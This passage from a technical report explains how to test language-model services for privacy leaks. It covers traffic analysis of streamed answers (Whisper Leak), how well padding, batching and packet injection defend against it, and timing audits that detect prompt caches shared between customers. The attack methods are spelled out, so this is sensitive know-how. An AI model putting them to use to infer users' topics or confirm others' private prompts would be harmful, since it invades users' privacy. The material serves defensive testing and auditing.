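background traces without an error. The table applies this to an attacker with 20% recall.

| Background conversations per target (B) | Lowest precision compatible with no errors in 2,343 | Error-free traces needed to support 50% precision |
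|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 150 |
| 100 | 61% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 150,000 |

A test of Whisper Leak's apparent size can therefore support a claim of 50% precision up to about 156 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, a claim of 50% precision would take 150,000 background traces, and a claim of 90% would take 1.35 million. The largest collection McDonald and Bar Or describe, 121,111 conversations with one model, had roughly 109,000 background traces, too few for even the 50% claim if all of them had gone into the test set. At the pace of their main study, one machine would need about seven weeks to collect 150,000, which is a lot for an outside auditor but not for a large provider.

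A provider could save time by using its own customers' unlabeled traffic as background, as the Tor team did. This raises a privacy question. It also creates a statistical problem, because some of those customers will have asked about the target topic. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, a sample of 150,000 will contain about 15 such conversations, and an attacker with 20% recall will correctly flag about three. Testers who assume that all the traffic is background would count those three as false positives. Shadbeh and colleagues kept this problem small by choosing obscure web pages as targets.

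The rule of three also assumes that the testers fixed the attacker and the cut-off before looking at the background test traces. If they try nine attackers and report the one with no false positives, its true false-positive rate may well be above the bound.

### Why the uncertainty cuts both ways

None of this shows that the attack fails. A perfect attacker would make no errors in 2,343, but a rather poor one would also achieve that fairly often. The projections that look reassuring are just as uncertain. One false positive in 2,343 gives an exact 95% interval for f from about one in 90,000 to one in 420. At 50% recall, the published precision of 10.5% could therefore be anything from 2% to 82%. That is too uncertain to reassure a provider, just as the 100% figure is too uncertain for a critic to take literally.

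The researchers wrote that "conservative interpretation is warranted" because real performance depends on the traffic and the mix of topics. In the announcement, McDonald and Bar Or added that the volume and diversity of their data limit the precision estimates. Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, because real users ask about tax fraud and bankruptcy more often than a random set of Quora questions might suggest, which could raise f. An attacker with more training data could lower it.

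Recall is uncertain too, because each trial tested only 20 phrasings. A recall of 20% could mean the attacker recognised one in five traces of every phrasing, or every trace of four phrasings and none of the rest. In the second case, the evidence amounts to four successes out of 20, with a 95% interval from 6% to 44%. Testers can account for this by resampling whole phrasings, with all their repetitions, when they calculate an interval.

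### Watching one person over time

An operator who can link conversations to the same user can wait for several flags before acting, so targeting can be reliable even on services where a flag on one conversation has low precision.

Suppose, for example, that for every user interested in the topic there are 10,000 who are not. Each user has 20 conversations, and the interested user devotes five of theirs to the topic. The attacker has 20% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 2,343. Errors are independent across conversations, even those of the same user.

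| Operator acts after | Share of interested users caught | Share of suspects who are interested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 67% | 0.8% |
| 2 flags | 27% | 44% |
| 3 flags | 6% | 99% |

The operator makes an almost worthless alarm nearly certain to be correct by waiting for a third flag, but misses most interested users. Longer observation would catch more of them.

This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. An accountant who often asks about financial regulation, for example, may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Suppose that one uninterested user in 1,000 is like this, and that the attacker wrongly flags 5% of that user's conversations. The overall false-positive rate hardly changes, but the share of users flagged three times who are really interested falls from 99% to about 7%. Testers cannot detect this problem by testing on separate conversations. They would need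 sets of conversations from realistic users, and would have to count errors per user.

Users' habits can also help the operator. Liu and colleagues describe a 2002 result by Kesdogan and others, which showed that long enough observation inevitably erodes the anonymity of people who communicate anonymously in regular patterns. A low score on single conversations is therefore weak evidence that a service protects someone who returns to the same subject every day.

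### Measures that do not depend on one classifier

All the figures so far measure how well a particular attacker does, and a better one may exist. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much the traffic itself reveals about the secret. It is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing the traffic reduces uncertainty about the secret. If ten answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and traffic that always revealed the answer would leak all 3.32.

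In their 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that one group of features leaked 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify which of ten models had produced a response. These features describe the number of bytes in each burst, an unbroken run of packets travelling in the same direction. The estimate covers only the model's identity, not how much the traffic reveals about the topic.

Fano's inequality turns such a figure into a ceiling on accuracy. For k equally likely answers and an error probability e,

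remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e log₂(k − 1)

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is wrong. With 0.30 bits remaining and ten models, e has to be at least about 3%, so no classifier that uses only these features can be right more than about 97% of the time. There is also a floor. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting*, use the fact that the best possible attacker's accuracy is at least 2 to the power I, divided by k, where I is the mutual information. Here that is 81%. The benchmark's own classifier reached 86.85% with the burst features, comfortably between the two.

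The range is often much wider. In the same benchmark, gaps between packets leaked 1.68 bits, which puts the best attacker's accuracy between 32% and 74%. The measured accuracy was 59.4%, so within these bounds a better attacker could gain anywhere from zero to about 15 points.

The ceiling is a guarantee only if the information figure is right. Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that figure from a limited number of traces, using an approximation that treats the remaining features as independent for any given model. They warn that the gap between the ceiling and their classifier reflects a loose bound and a finite sample, and does not measure how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. If the estimate is too low, the ceiling is also too low and understates the risk. The ceiling also covers only the features used to calculate it, so an attacker who finds another useful signal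 can exceed it.

Website-fingerprinting researchers have tried several ways to get firmer bounds. Cherubin's 2017 work, discussed in both papers by Liu, Cheng and Liu, based a privacy measure on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. A lower bound on that error applies even to attacks nobody has built yet, but testers still have to estimate it from traces. Tamaraw, a defence from 2014, gets its bound from its design, which sends traffic at fixed rates and pads it to set block lengths. If several pages then produce exactly the same trace, no attacker can tell them apart, however much data they collect. That proof holds only as long as the running service sends traffic as the design specifies.

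Lower bounds on leakage can show that a leak exists, but not that a service is safe. In their work on many-class attacks, Liu and colleagues measured leakage from visits to 95 websites under three defences. For each defence, the 95% interval for mutual information was entirely above zero. Small samples are a problem here too. The team left a fourth defence out of their main comparison because its estimate was unstable, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.37 bits.

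Mutual information can look negligible for a rare topic even when the danger is serious. If one conversation in 10,001 is on the topic, the uncertainty about whether a given conversation is on it totals only about 0.0015 bits. Even a perfect attacker could learn no more than that, so a leak of less than 0.002 bits can be a complete loss of privacy. Liu and colleagues recognise that their lower bound on accuracy becomes uninformative when some answers are much more common than others. They suggest using balanced accuracy instead, which for a single topic is the average of recall and the share of background traffic correctly left unflagged. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, but because it is an average, it can still understate the risk. An attacker with 10% recall and no false positives has a balanced accuracy of 55%, barely above guessing, even though every person they flag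 is flagged correctly.

To cap precision, a guarantee has to limit the ratio of r to f. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what an output reveals about its input, can do this. In its simplest form, if the guarantee applies to any pair of conversations, r is at most e^ε times f, where the designer chooses ε. Precision can then be no higher than e^ε / (e^ε + B). If ε is 5 and B is 10,000, the cap is 1.5% for any attacker. But under standard accounting, ε adds up over repeated observations. After two conversations by the same user, ε is 10 and the cap rises to 69%, so a provider that offers such a guarantee should state how many conversations it covers.

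### Wording a test result

"The attack achieved 98%" and "the service passed" both leave out most of what a reader needs. A useful result names the attacker, the data, the route, the dates and the uncertainty, and gives precision for more than one base rate. It should also name the exact model. Bar Or said on Microsoft's podcast that an attacker might have to train a separate classifier for each one, because they behave so differently. Here is a model wording for an invented service, with invented numbers:

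> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, the security team tested whether a passive network observer could recognise English questions about asylum in single-question conversations with Example Chat. The test covered the web app in its default settings, running model version 4.1, from two data-centre networks. The team trained three classifiers on packet sizes and times from the same service, chose the best one and its cut-off on validation data, and ran it once on the test set. That set contained 2,000 target traces from 200 phrasings absent from training, and 150,000 background traces, including questions on other areas of immigration law. The classifier flagged 21% of the target traces (95% interval 17% to 26%, resampling whole phrasings) and two of the background traces (0.0013%, exact 95% interval 0.00016% to 0.0048%). If one conversation in 1,001 were about asylum, about 94% of flags would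 be correct (81% to 99%). If one in 10,001 were, about 61% would be (30% to 93%). Both of these ranges assume that the classifier flags exactly 21% of target conversations and that background traffic is like that in the test. The team did not test other topics, the phone app, the API, repeated observation of one user, or leaks between customers through shared caches. The result applies to this attacker and to the service as it ran on those dates.

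## Testing padding, batching and other countermeasures

A provider can hide more from a network observer by changing the size of its messages, how many it sends or when it sends them. All of these changes use extra bandwidth or add delay, and those that add little of either still leak some information. To measure how much a countermeasure helps on a particular service, testers have to repeat the baseline test with it switched on, using an attack trained on the protected traffic.

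McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures in Whisper Leak. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect with any of the three.

| Countermeasure | Host | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Source of the protected traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Recorded from the live service |
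| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulated on recorded traces |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulated on recorded traces |

These figures don't show which countermeasure works best, because the padding result comes from a defence Microsoft was running, while the researchers simulated the other two by editing old recordings. The simulations leave out anything else that would change if the provider rebuilt its streaming. In all three cases the attacker's score fell by only three to five points and stayed far above chance.

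### Random padding

Random padding, the method Cloudflare chose in 2024, hides the exact length of each token but leaves the number of messages and their timing unchanged. An observer can also remove much of the randomness by averaging.

Suppose the server adds between 0 and 31 bytes, each equally likely. The standard deviation of the padding is √((32² − 1)/12), or 9.2 bytes. Most English tokens differ in length by only a few bytes, so one message reveals very little. But the observer can learn that the padding averages 15.5 bytes and subtract this from the average message size. For an answer of 300 messages, the standard error of the result is

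9.2 / √300 ≈ 0.5 bytes

From a single answer, an observer can estimate the average token length to within about half a byte, ignoring variation in token length. That may not be enough to distinguish two topics whose tokens average 4.5 and 4.8 characters, but ten answers on the same topic would reduce the error to 0.17 bytes. Padding of 0 to 255 bytes would raise the single-answer error to 4.3 bytes, but would add an average of 127.5 bytes to each message. A classifier can also use averages over parts of an answer, as well as timing, which padding doesn't change.

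McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of padding by recording traffic from Microsoft's service with and without it in parallel. They think the remaining leak comes from timing and from sizes added up over many messages. They judge that the attack would "likely no longer present a practical risk under current attack techniques", though better methods could change that.

They may be right, but their published score does not show it. With padding, their attacker scored 92.9%, close to the 93.4% that their best attacker reached without padding on the same model and host in the main study. They do not report precision for padded traffic when the topic is rare, which is the measure that matters in practice. They also tested the padding only with LightGBM, although the BERT-based attacker had done better on that service. Both researchers work for Microsoft, whose defence they were testing.

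In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested several amounts of padding against a different attack, which used packet sizes to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They ran the attack on three systems, each with a different method of speculative decoding.

| Method | No padding | 0 to 6 bytes | 0 to 48 bytes | Payload with 0 to 48 bytes | Fixed 1,024 bytes |
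|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 25.6% | 3.6% | 5.1 times | 3.2% |
| REST | 100% | 90.4% | 27.2% | 8.2 times | 2.0% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 26.8% | 4.8% | 6.3 times | 2.0% |

In their summary, Wei and colleagues say random padding cuts the attack's accuracy by 70% and makes payloads up to 8.7 times as large. These figures are for REST, the hardest of the three systems to protect. The 8.7 figure comes from a second set of questions, on which padding cut accuracy against REST from 100% to 34.4%. On the other two systems, the same padding reduced the attack's accuracy to close to that of guessing.

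The padding also increases total message size by much less than the multiple, because the multiple is relative to the token text alone. In Cloudflare's sample traffic, each message carried 91 bytes of overhead and a token of a few bytes. This padding adds an average of 24 bytes, which would make such a message about a quarter larger.

### Fixed-size padding

If the server pads every message to the same size, an attacker cannot exploit the average message size. Wei and colleagues padded the contents of each message to 1,024 bytes and report that this reduced attack accuracy by 98% but made the payload 230 times as large. With Cloudflare's overhead included, each whole message would be about twelve times as large, and an answer of 300 messages would take up roughly 335 kilobytes instead of 29.

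They chose 1,024 bytes because some systems produce as many as 128 tokens in one step. A service that sends one token at a time could use a much smaller size. Padding to 32 bytes would add about 27 bytes to an average token, compared with an average of 15.5 for random padding of 0 to 31 bytes. Ordinary tokens would then all be the same size, though an unusually long one would need a second block and stand out. For a service that puts a steady number of tokens in each message, fixed padding looks like a better trade-off than random padding.

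The server has to pad the whole message rather than each token separately. When Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, a message with three tokens was three times as long as a message with one. At a low temperature, the attack still identified the question about 40% to 50% of the time on LADE and about 80% on BiLD.

Even perfect padding does not hide the number of messages or their timing. In a simulation by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, padding lowered their topic classifier's accuracy to what it achieved using only the number of tokens that arrived together. The table shows how often the classifier identified the correct one of ten topics from those counts alone.

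| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% |

DeepSeek's models produce a varying number of tokens at each step, and that number depends on the text. The GPT-4o API traffic almost always carried two tokens per packet, so the counts revealed almost nothing. The same padding would therefore stop this classifier almost completely on the GPT-4o API but leave DeepSeek's users exposed. A provider cannot assume that padding will work as well on its own service as it did on another company's.

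Agents leak information through the pattern of their work as well as through message sizes. Pouryousef and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of ten tasks a team of agents was performing. When they removed every feature based on packet size or byte count, accuracy fell from about 86% to between 54% and 59%, still more than five times the rate for guessing. Removing features only approximates the effect of padding real traffic, but the result suggests that a provider should test its agents separately before relying on padding.

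### Batching

A server that batches waits until it has several tokens and sends them together. The observer sees the total length of the batch instead of the length of each token. For example, the five tokens of "I have an itchy rash" would travel as one 20-character message, and 1,451 different sequences of five token lengths between one and seven add up to 20. The observer also has fewer gaps between messages to time, but can still see the length of each batch, the length of the whole answer and the pace at which it arrives.

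Batching tokens delays the text. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, the median gap between messages ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. If each message carried one token, batches of five would delay the first text by 76 to 208 milliseconds, which few users would mind. With batches of 20, the text would appear in jumps 0.4 to 1 second apart.

In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. GPT-4o mini was the exception, for reasons they could not explain. Results from services that already sent several tokens per message are less encouraging:

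| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best attacker's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% |

The table does not measure the effect of batching, because nobody knows what these services would have leaked without it. It does show that sending five tokens per message is not safe in general. Wei and colleagues put the output of 20 decoding steps in each message and still identified the question 52% of the time on REST, although accuracy fell to about 10% on the other two systems.

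Testers should also find out what triggers a batch. If the server sends a message after every five tokens, the time between messages reveals how fast the model produced the tokens. If it sends whatever is ready every 200 milliseconds, the message sizes reveal that speed instead. An attacker who uses only timing or only size could miss the leak.

The extreme form of batching is to send the whole answer at once, and Microsoft advises users who worry about privacy to choose services without streaming. An observer then sees only the size of the answer and the time it took, which can still reveal information such as the target language of a translation.

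### Packet injection

Packet injection mixes dummy messages with the real ones, and the user's software discards the dummies. McDonald and Bar Or prefer this method to sending at a constant rate because it doesn't delay the real tokens. In their simulation, dummies arrived at random intervals averaging half the usual gap between messages, with sizes drawn to resemble those of real messages. The traffic grew to two or three times its original volume.

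The benefit of injection varied widely between models. When the attacker used sizes alone, injection cut the AUPRC from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's service. It did not help for Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the AUPRC went from 81.0% to 81.7%.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated injecting dummy packets by copying real packets to random positions in the trace. They report that accuracy fell by an average of only 2% when they added up to 20% more packets. But in four of the six tests, the classifier did slightly better with the dummies than without them. In another, it was right 68.8% of the time with 1% dummies, 94.0% with 5% and 30.0% with 20%. Adding more dummies should not make the attack much easier, so the training was probably unstable.

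This makes their results at higher rates hard to interpret. With one dummy packet for every real one, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%, but McDonald and Bar Or's attacker scored 93.3% against GPT-4o mini with more dummies per real packet. The scores are not directly comparable because the tasks were different. Even so, a low score may only mean that one classifier failed to learn from noisy data, and a stronger one might succeed.

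### Constant-rate sending

A server can also send messages of one size at fixed intervals, using dummy messages when it has no text ready. Every answer then looks the same while it is being sent. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) tested this on streams of 40 videos. Without protection, two classifiers identified the video 61% and 99% of the time. With constant-rate sending, both scored 2.5%, the same as guessing.

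Even if the server sends packets at a fixed rate, the answer's duration leaks if the server stops when the answer ends. To prevent this, the server has to keep sending for a set time or round every answer up to one of a few durations, as the website defence Tamaraw does with its block lengths. The rate is also a compromise, because the user waits if the model produces text faster than the rate allows, and the server sends dummy packets if the model is slower.

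Sending video at a constant rate takes a lot of bandwidth, because the server has to send at its peak rate all the time. Text needs much less. A 200-byte message every 50 milliseconds comes to 4 kilobytes per second. One user would hardly notice that, but a provider with a million answers in progress would be sending 4 gigabytes per second. None of the studies discussed here measured constant-rate sending on language model traffic, so it would be worth trying for a provider that wants strong protection.

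### Shaping with differential privacy

NetShaper is a compromise between constant-rate sending and ad hoc noise. It queues outgoing data and, at regular intervals, counts the waiting bytes, adds a random number to the count and sends that many bytes. If 300 bytes are waiting and the random number is 120, it sends 420 bytes, including 120 dummy bytes. If the random number is −80, it sends 220 bytes and leaves the other 80 in the queue.

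The random numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

Here Δ is the largest difference between two streams, within a chosen period, that the privacy guarantee covers. ε is the privacy loss, which also caps an attacker's precision, and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. If δ is one in a million, hiding a difference of 500 bytes with ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2,650 bytes in every interval. A chat answer may produce only a few hundred bytes per interval, so most of the traffic would be dummy data.

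The privacy loss accumulates over the intervals. Sabzi and colleagues calculate that a setting with ε = 1 for five seconds of video has a total loss of 8.92 after five minutes and 38.8 after an hour. If one conversation in 10,001 were on the target topic, a loss of 1 would limit an attacker's precision to about 0.03%, ignoring δ. A loss of 8.92 would raise that limit to 43%, and a loss of 38.8 would effectively remove it. A 30-second chat answer would need 300 measurements, as many as the five-minute video, if the system measured the queue every 100 milliseconds.

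In practice the attacks failed at far weaker settings. Even with ε at about 1,000, the stronger of the two classifiers could not identify the videos. But Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that even an ε of 200 is too large for the guarantee to mean much. An operator who picks such a setting to save bandwidth is relying on the failure of today's classifiers, as with random padding, and has to keep testing.

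NetShaper used about a thousandth of the extra bandwidth of constant-rate sending, partly because the researchers set the constant rate for the peak load of 1,000 clients. The delay depended mainly on the interval. For small responses of 1.4 kilobytes, the average response time was 30 milliseconds with a 10-millisecond interval and 77 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond one. These measurements come from video and web traffic and may not carry over to language models.

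Both ends of the connection need the software. The prototype runs at the edge of an organisation's network, which would suit a company that sends all its prompts to one provider better than a person using a phone. The researchers suggest that a VPN client could also run it. They put the dummy bytes in ordinary data frames rather than the padding frames built into QUIC, the transport protocol they used. The receiver does not acknowledge padding frames, so an observer could have told dummy traffic from real data. Tests of packet injection should check for similar differences.

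### Checking that the padding is on

OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded to Whisper Leak with padding. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed messages, Microsoft copied that field for the models it hosts on Azure, and Mistral added a field called "p". McDonald and Bar Or list xAI as having fixed the problem too, but do not describe how.

OpenAI includes the padding field by default, but API customers can set `include_obfuscation` to false to save bandwidth if they trust the network. *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, described this option in December 2025, and *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the equivalent page for Java, describes the same option for a different interface to OpenAI's models. Someone who uses an app built on OpenAI's API therefore depends on a setting that the app's developer chose and that the user cannot see.

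The documentation also leaves the type of padding unclear. OpenAI writes that the random characters "normalize payload sizes", which sounds like padding to a common size, while Microsoft describes a random sequence of variable length. Testers can find out by recording their own traffic and comparing the size of each message with the text it contained. If the sizes cluster at a few values, the service is rounding message sizes up. If tokens of equal length produce a spread of sizes, the padding is random, and an observer can average it out.

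Testers need to repeat this check on every route listed for the baseline test, with each client version still in use. Counting the share of messages that carry padding is also useful, because a service might leave it out of the first message, the last one, refusals or tool calls. If another server sits between the provider and the user, a padding field in the provider's response does not show that the user's connection is padded. Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose model server padded its output but whose web server passed the text on one token at a time. On the connection between the web server and the user, their classifier still identified 91.6% of medical topics and 89.6% of legal ones.

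Researchers found that common web frameworks had no support for padding, and that adding fields to the standard message format can break other software. App developers who want padding may therefore have to build it themselves, and testers should record the traffic between the user and the app.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Anyone can open an account, record protected traffic and train on it. The test should therefore assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the countermeasure and has done exactly that. Three combinations of training and test data give a useful comparison:

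| Attacker trains on | Attacker is tested on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected traffic | Unprotected traffic | The leak without the countermeasure |
| Unprotected traffic | Protected traffic | The success of an attacker who has not noticed the change |
| Protected traffic | Protected traffic | The leak that remains |

The second score is often much lower than the third, so a provider who reports the second will overstate the protection. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two light countermeasures against an attacker who tries to identify the model. Adding instructions around the user's prompt cut the attacker's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. But the classifier had been trained on one fixed configuration, and an attacker who retrained on the altered traffic might recover much of the lost accuracy.

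Testers should collect protected and unprotected traffic at the same time, randomly turning the countermeasure on or off for each request. Otherwise they may mistake a change in the service for an effect of the countermeasure. In Whisper Leak, two unprotected collections from the same model on Microsoft's service differed by about six points, which is more than the effect of padding. Comparing the padded score of 92.9% with the 91.3% that LightGBM reached in the main study would even suggest that padding helped the attack. OpenAI lets any API customer turn its countermeasure off, which makes this comparison easy. On other services, the provider may have to supply a switch for the test.

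As in the baseline test, one classifier is not enough to test a countermeasure. Sabzi and colleagues trained two classifiers on unprotected streams of 100 videos. An established design identified the right video 1% of the time, the same as guessing, while their newer one did so more than 99% of the time.

The attacker should also use features suited to the defence. Against random padding, these include average and total sizes over different parts of the answer. Against injection, the attacker can first try to pick out the dummies. When testing padding, it is also useful to score the attacker on timing alone. If that score matches the combined score for size and timing, more padding probably won't help and the engineers should work on timing instead.

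A classifier generally needs more examples when the traces are noisy. Testers can train on a quarter, a half and all of the protected traces to see whether the score is still rising. If it is, an attacker who collects more traces would do better than the test suggests. If the attack fails completely, testers should run the same code on a weaker version of the defence, such as padding of 0 to 3 bytes. If it fails there too, the code may be broken.

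The report should give the full set of baseline figures with and without the countermeasure, because after a five-point drop in AUPRC the attacker's confident flags could be nearly all wrong or still nearly all right.

### Tests since the 2025 fixes

Of these results, only McDonald and Bar Or's measurement on Azure tests padding that a major model provider deployed. They also observed that OpenAI's field makes the attack substantially less effective, but gave no figures.

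Zhang, Wu and colleagues published their study in October 2025, after OpenAI had added padding, but did not test it. They list OpenAI's API as using only batching, and knew of no API provider except Cloudflare that claimed to pad. They may have collected their data before the change. They also rebuilt some of the trace information from the plaintext of the answers, a method that can omit padding. They did not run their attack on the GPT, Claude or Gemini chatbots, which they considered the best protected of the routes they examined.

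The September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is newer, but it tested only models they hosted themselves. There appears to be no published independent test of the padding now used by OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI, and no published measurement of padding and batching combined. Customers who need to know how well these defenses work will have to ask the provider for its results or record the traffic and run the test themselves.

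## Testing for leaks between customers through shared caches

Padding and batching do not stop one customer from probing a cache shared with others. Testing for leaks through the cache is much cheaper than testing for traffic analysis. It takes two accounts, a script and a few dollars' worth of prompts, so an outside auditor or a customer can often do it without the provider's help.

### How prompt caching works

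The intermediate results in a prompt cache are called key-value states. The model computes one set of these numbers for each token as it reads the prompt, and uses the sets from earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

In ordinary chat models, a token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the states for those tokens are the same, so the service can store them after the first prompt and reuse them for the second. It then has to process only the rest of the second prompt, and the first token of the response arrives sooner. The prompts must match from the first token, as Gu and colleagues illustrate with "The quick brown fox jumps". The service can reuse the states for the first four words if a later prompt starts "The quick brown fox runs", but it can't reuse any if the prompt starts "A quick brown fox".

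Real services cache only longer texts. OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models. It keeps cached text for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. It also reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, and discounts them by up to 95%. Another customer of such a service can therefore look for a cache hit in the reported count and the bill as well as in the response time.

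### What a cache hit tells a fellow customer

Suppose a customer obtains what looks like a rival's confidential system prompt, the instructions an app places before each user's message, and sends it to the provider for the first time. If the service reports cached tokens or answers unusually fast, someone else who shares the cache has recently sent the same text. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that this could confirm that a leaked prompt is genuine, or that another customer is working with a particular document.

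The minimum length gives little protection. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public sets of instructions from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens, so an agent's prompt has already passed the minimum when the user's private text begins.

Recovering text the attacker doesn't already have is much harder. One wrong token ends the match, and each guess enters the cache and can cause a misleading hit later. Gu and colleagues could not recover such text in practice. Sun and colleagues recovered a short artificial text they had planted from a second account, on one commercial route and with only four possible words at each position. A tester should therefore treat any cache sharing between unrelated customers as a failure, without waiting for proof that someone can extract whole prompts.

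### The timing audit

Gu and colleagues designed an audit that works even if the provider doesn't disclose its caching. The audit uses two accounts, one as the victim and the other as the attacker.

1. To time a miss, the attacker's account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. It limits the answer to one token, so the total response time is the time to first token.
2. To attempt a hit, the victim's account sends a new random prompt once, 5 times or 25 times. The attacker's account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and times the response.
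3. The testers collect 250 timings of each kind in random order.
4. A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the attempted hits were faster than the misses.

Each letter is one token, so every prompt has the same length. The chance that two random prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so the test avoids accidental hits and never probes another customer's text.

The testers run the audit at four levels, moving on only if they find caching at the previous one:

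| Level | Who plays victim and attacker | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same user | Identical |
| 2 | The same user | Same beginning, different ending |
| 3 | Two users in one organisation | Same beginning, different ending |
| 4 | Users in different organisations | Same beginning, different ending |

The first two levels show that the service caches and that the test can detect it. Without them, a negative result at level 4 would mean little. A test in which the victim sends each prompt 25 times uses about 34 million prompt tokens, which cost $1.69 to $8.44 on the small chat models of 2024.

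### The null hypothesis and false alarms

The null hypothesis is that nothing the victim sends affects how quickly the service answers the attacker. If it is true, both sets of timings come from the same distribution and any difference between them is due to chance.

For every possible response time, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of attempted hits that had arrived by then with the share of misses. It finds the largest amount by which the first share exceeds the second. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The test doesn't assume that response times follow any particular distribution, which makes it suitable for network delays.

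Gu and colleagues report caching only if the p-value is below 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings of each kind, the attempted hits must lead by at least 68 timings, or 27 percentage points. A service without caching would show such a lead by chance less than once in 100 million tests, so an auditor can check dozens of services with almost no risk of a false accusation. When the researchers ran several tests on one service, they divided the threshold by the number of tests.

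That guarantee holds only if the victim's earlier prompt is the only difference between the two kinds of probe. Sending the probes in random order keeps a busy hour from slowing only the misses. Testers should also use either an open connection for every probe or a new one for every probe, because opening a connection adds time.

### What the audit found in 2024

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of those eight shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Replicate, the p-value was the smallest possible with 250 timings each of attempted hits and misses, which means every attempted hit was faster than every miss.

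The result could differ between models at one provider. OpenAI's customers shared a cache for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, but the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini was shared only within an organisation. The same was true of Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic, the eighth provider. Both companies had documented this limit on sharing, so the audit's results were correct in two cases where the answer was known.

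The timing test also missed at least one cache. DeepSeek's responses reported cached tokens, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in timing. The token counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, as the company stated. The test also detected no cache at eight other providers, which may have had none or one that the test could not detect.

After the researchers disclosed their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

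### Provider policies and tests since then

OpenAI now states that organisations do not share caches. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Azure separates caches by subscription and that Anthropic recently narrowed its boundary from the organisation to the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Sun and colleagues add that the workspace boundary applies only to Anthropic's direct API; on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the boundary is still the organisation. Companies that run their own models need to check their settings, because vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, does not separate users' caches by default.

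Nobody appears to have repeated the whole audit. A review of model-service security, *From Models to Services* (2026), still cites the 2024 counts. The closest thing to a repeat is a smaller test that Fahey ran in November and December 2025 and reported in *CacheProbe* (2026). It covered one model at each of three providers, with 250 pairs of timings per set-up. Fahey also read the cached-token counts where providers supplied them.

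Fahey tested each provider directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' prompts to many providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own account with each provider, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. Customers can instead supply their own provider keys. The table shows the evidence of cache sharing between two accounts.

| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter's keys | Customers' own keys |
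|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | None | Cached tokens in 100% of probes | None |
| Fireworks | None | Faster responses (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | None |
| OpenAI | None | Cached tokens in 4.8% of probes | None |

Fireworks had shared its cache among all customers in 2024, so the direct result is consistent with a fix, although Fahey tested a different model. Fahey did not test the other five providers that had shared their caches.

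Fahey concludes that all three providers' caches leaked through OpenRouter. The OpenAI figure is well below the paper's threshold for detection, cached tokens in more than half the probes, but with random prompts even 12 hits in 250 are hard to explain without some sharing. For the direct tests, the paper's text gives p-values of 0.13 to 0.69, but its results table lists 0.0083 for Groq. That is far above 10⁻⁸, and Groq's token counts showed no sharing, but the test would be worth repeating with more samples.

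For OpenAI, the timing test failed to detect caching even when one account acted as both attacker and victim and the token counts proved that caching was on. The test's failure to find sharing between accounts is therefore no evidence of isolation, and the direct result for OpenAI rests on the token counts alone.

### A four-request check

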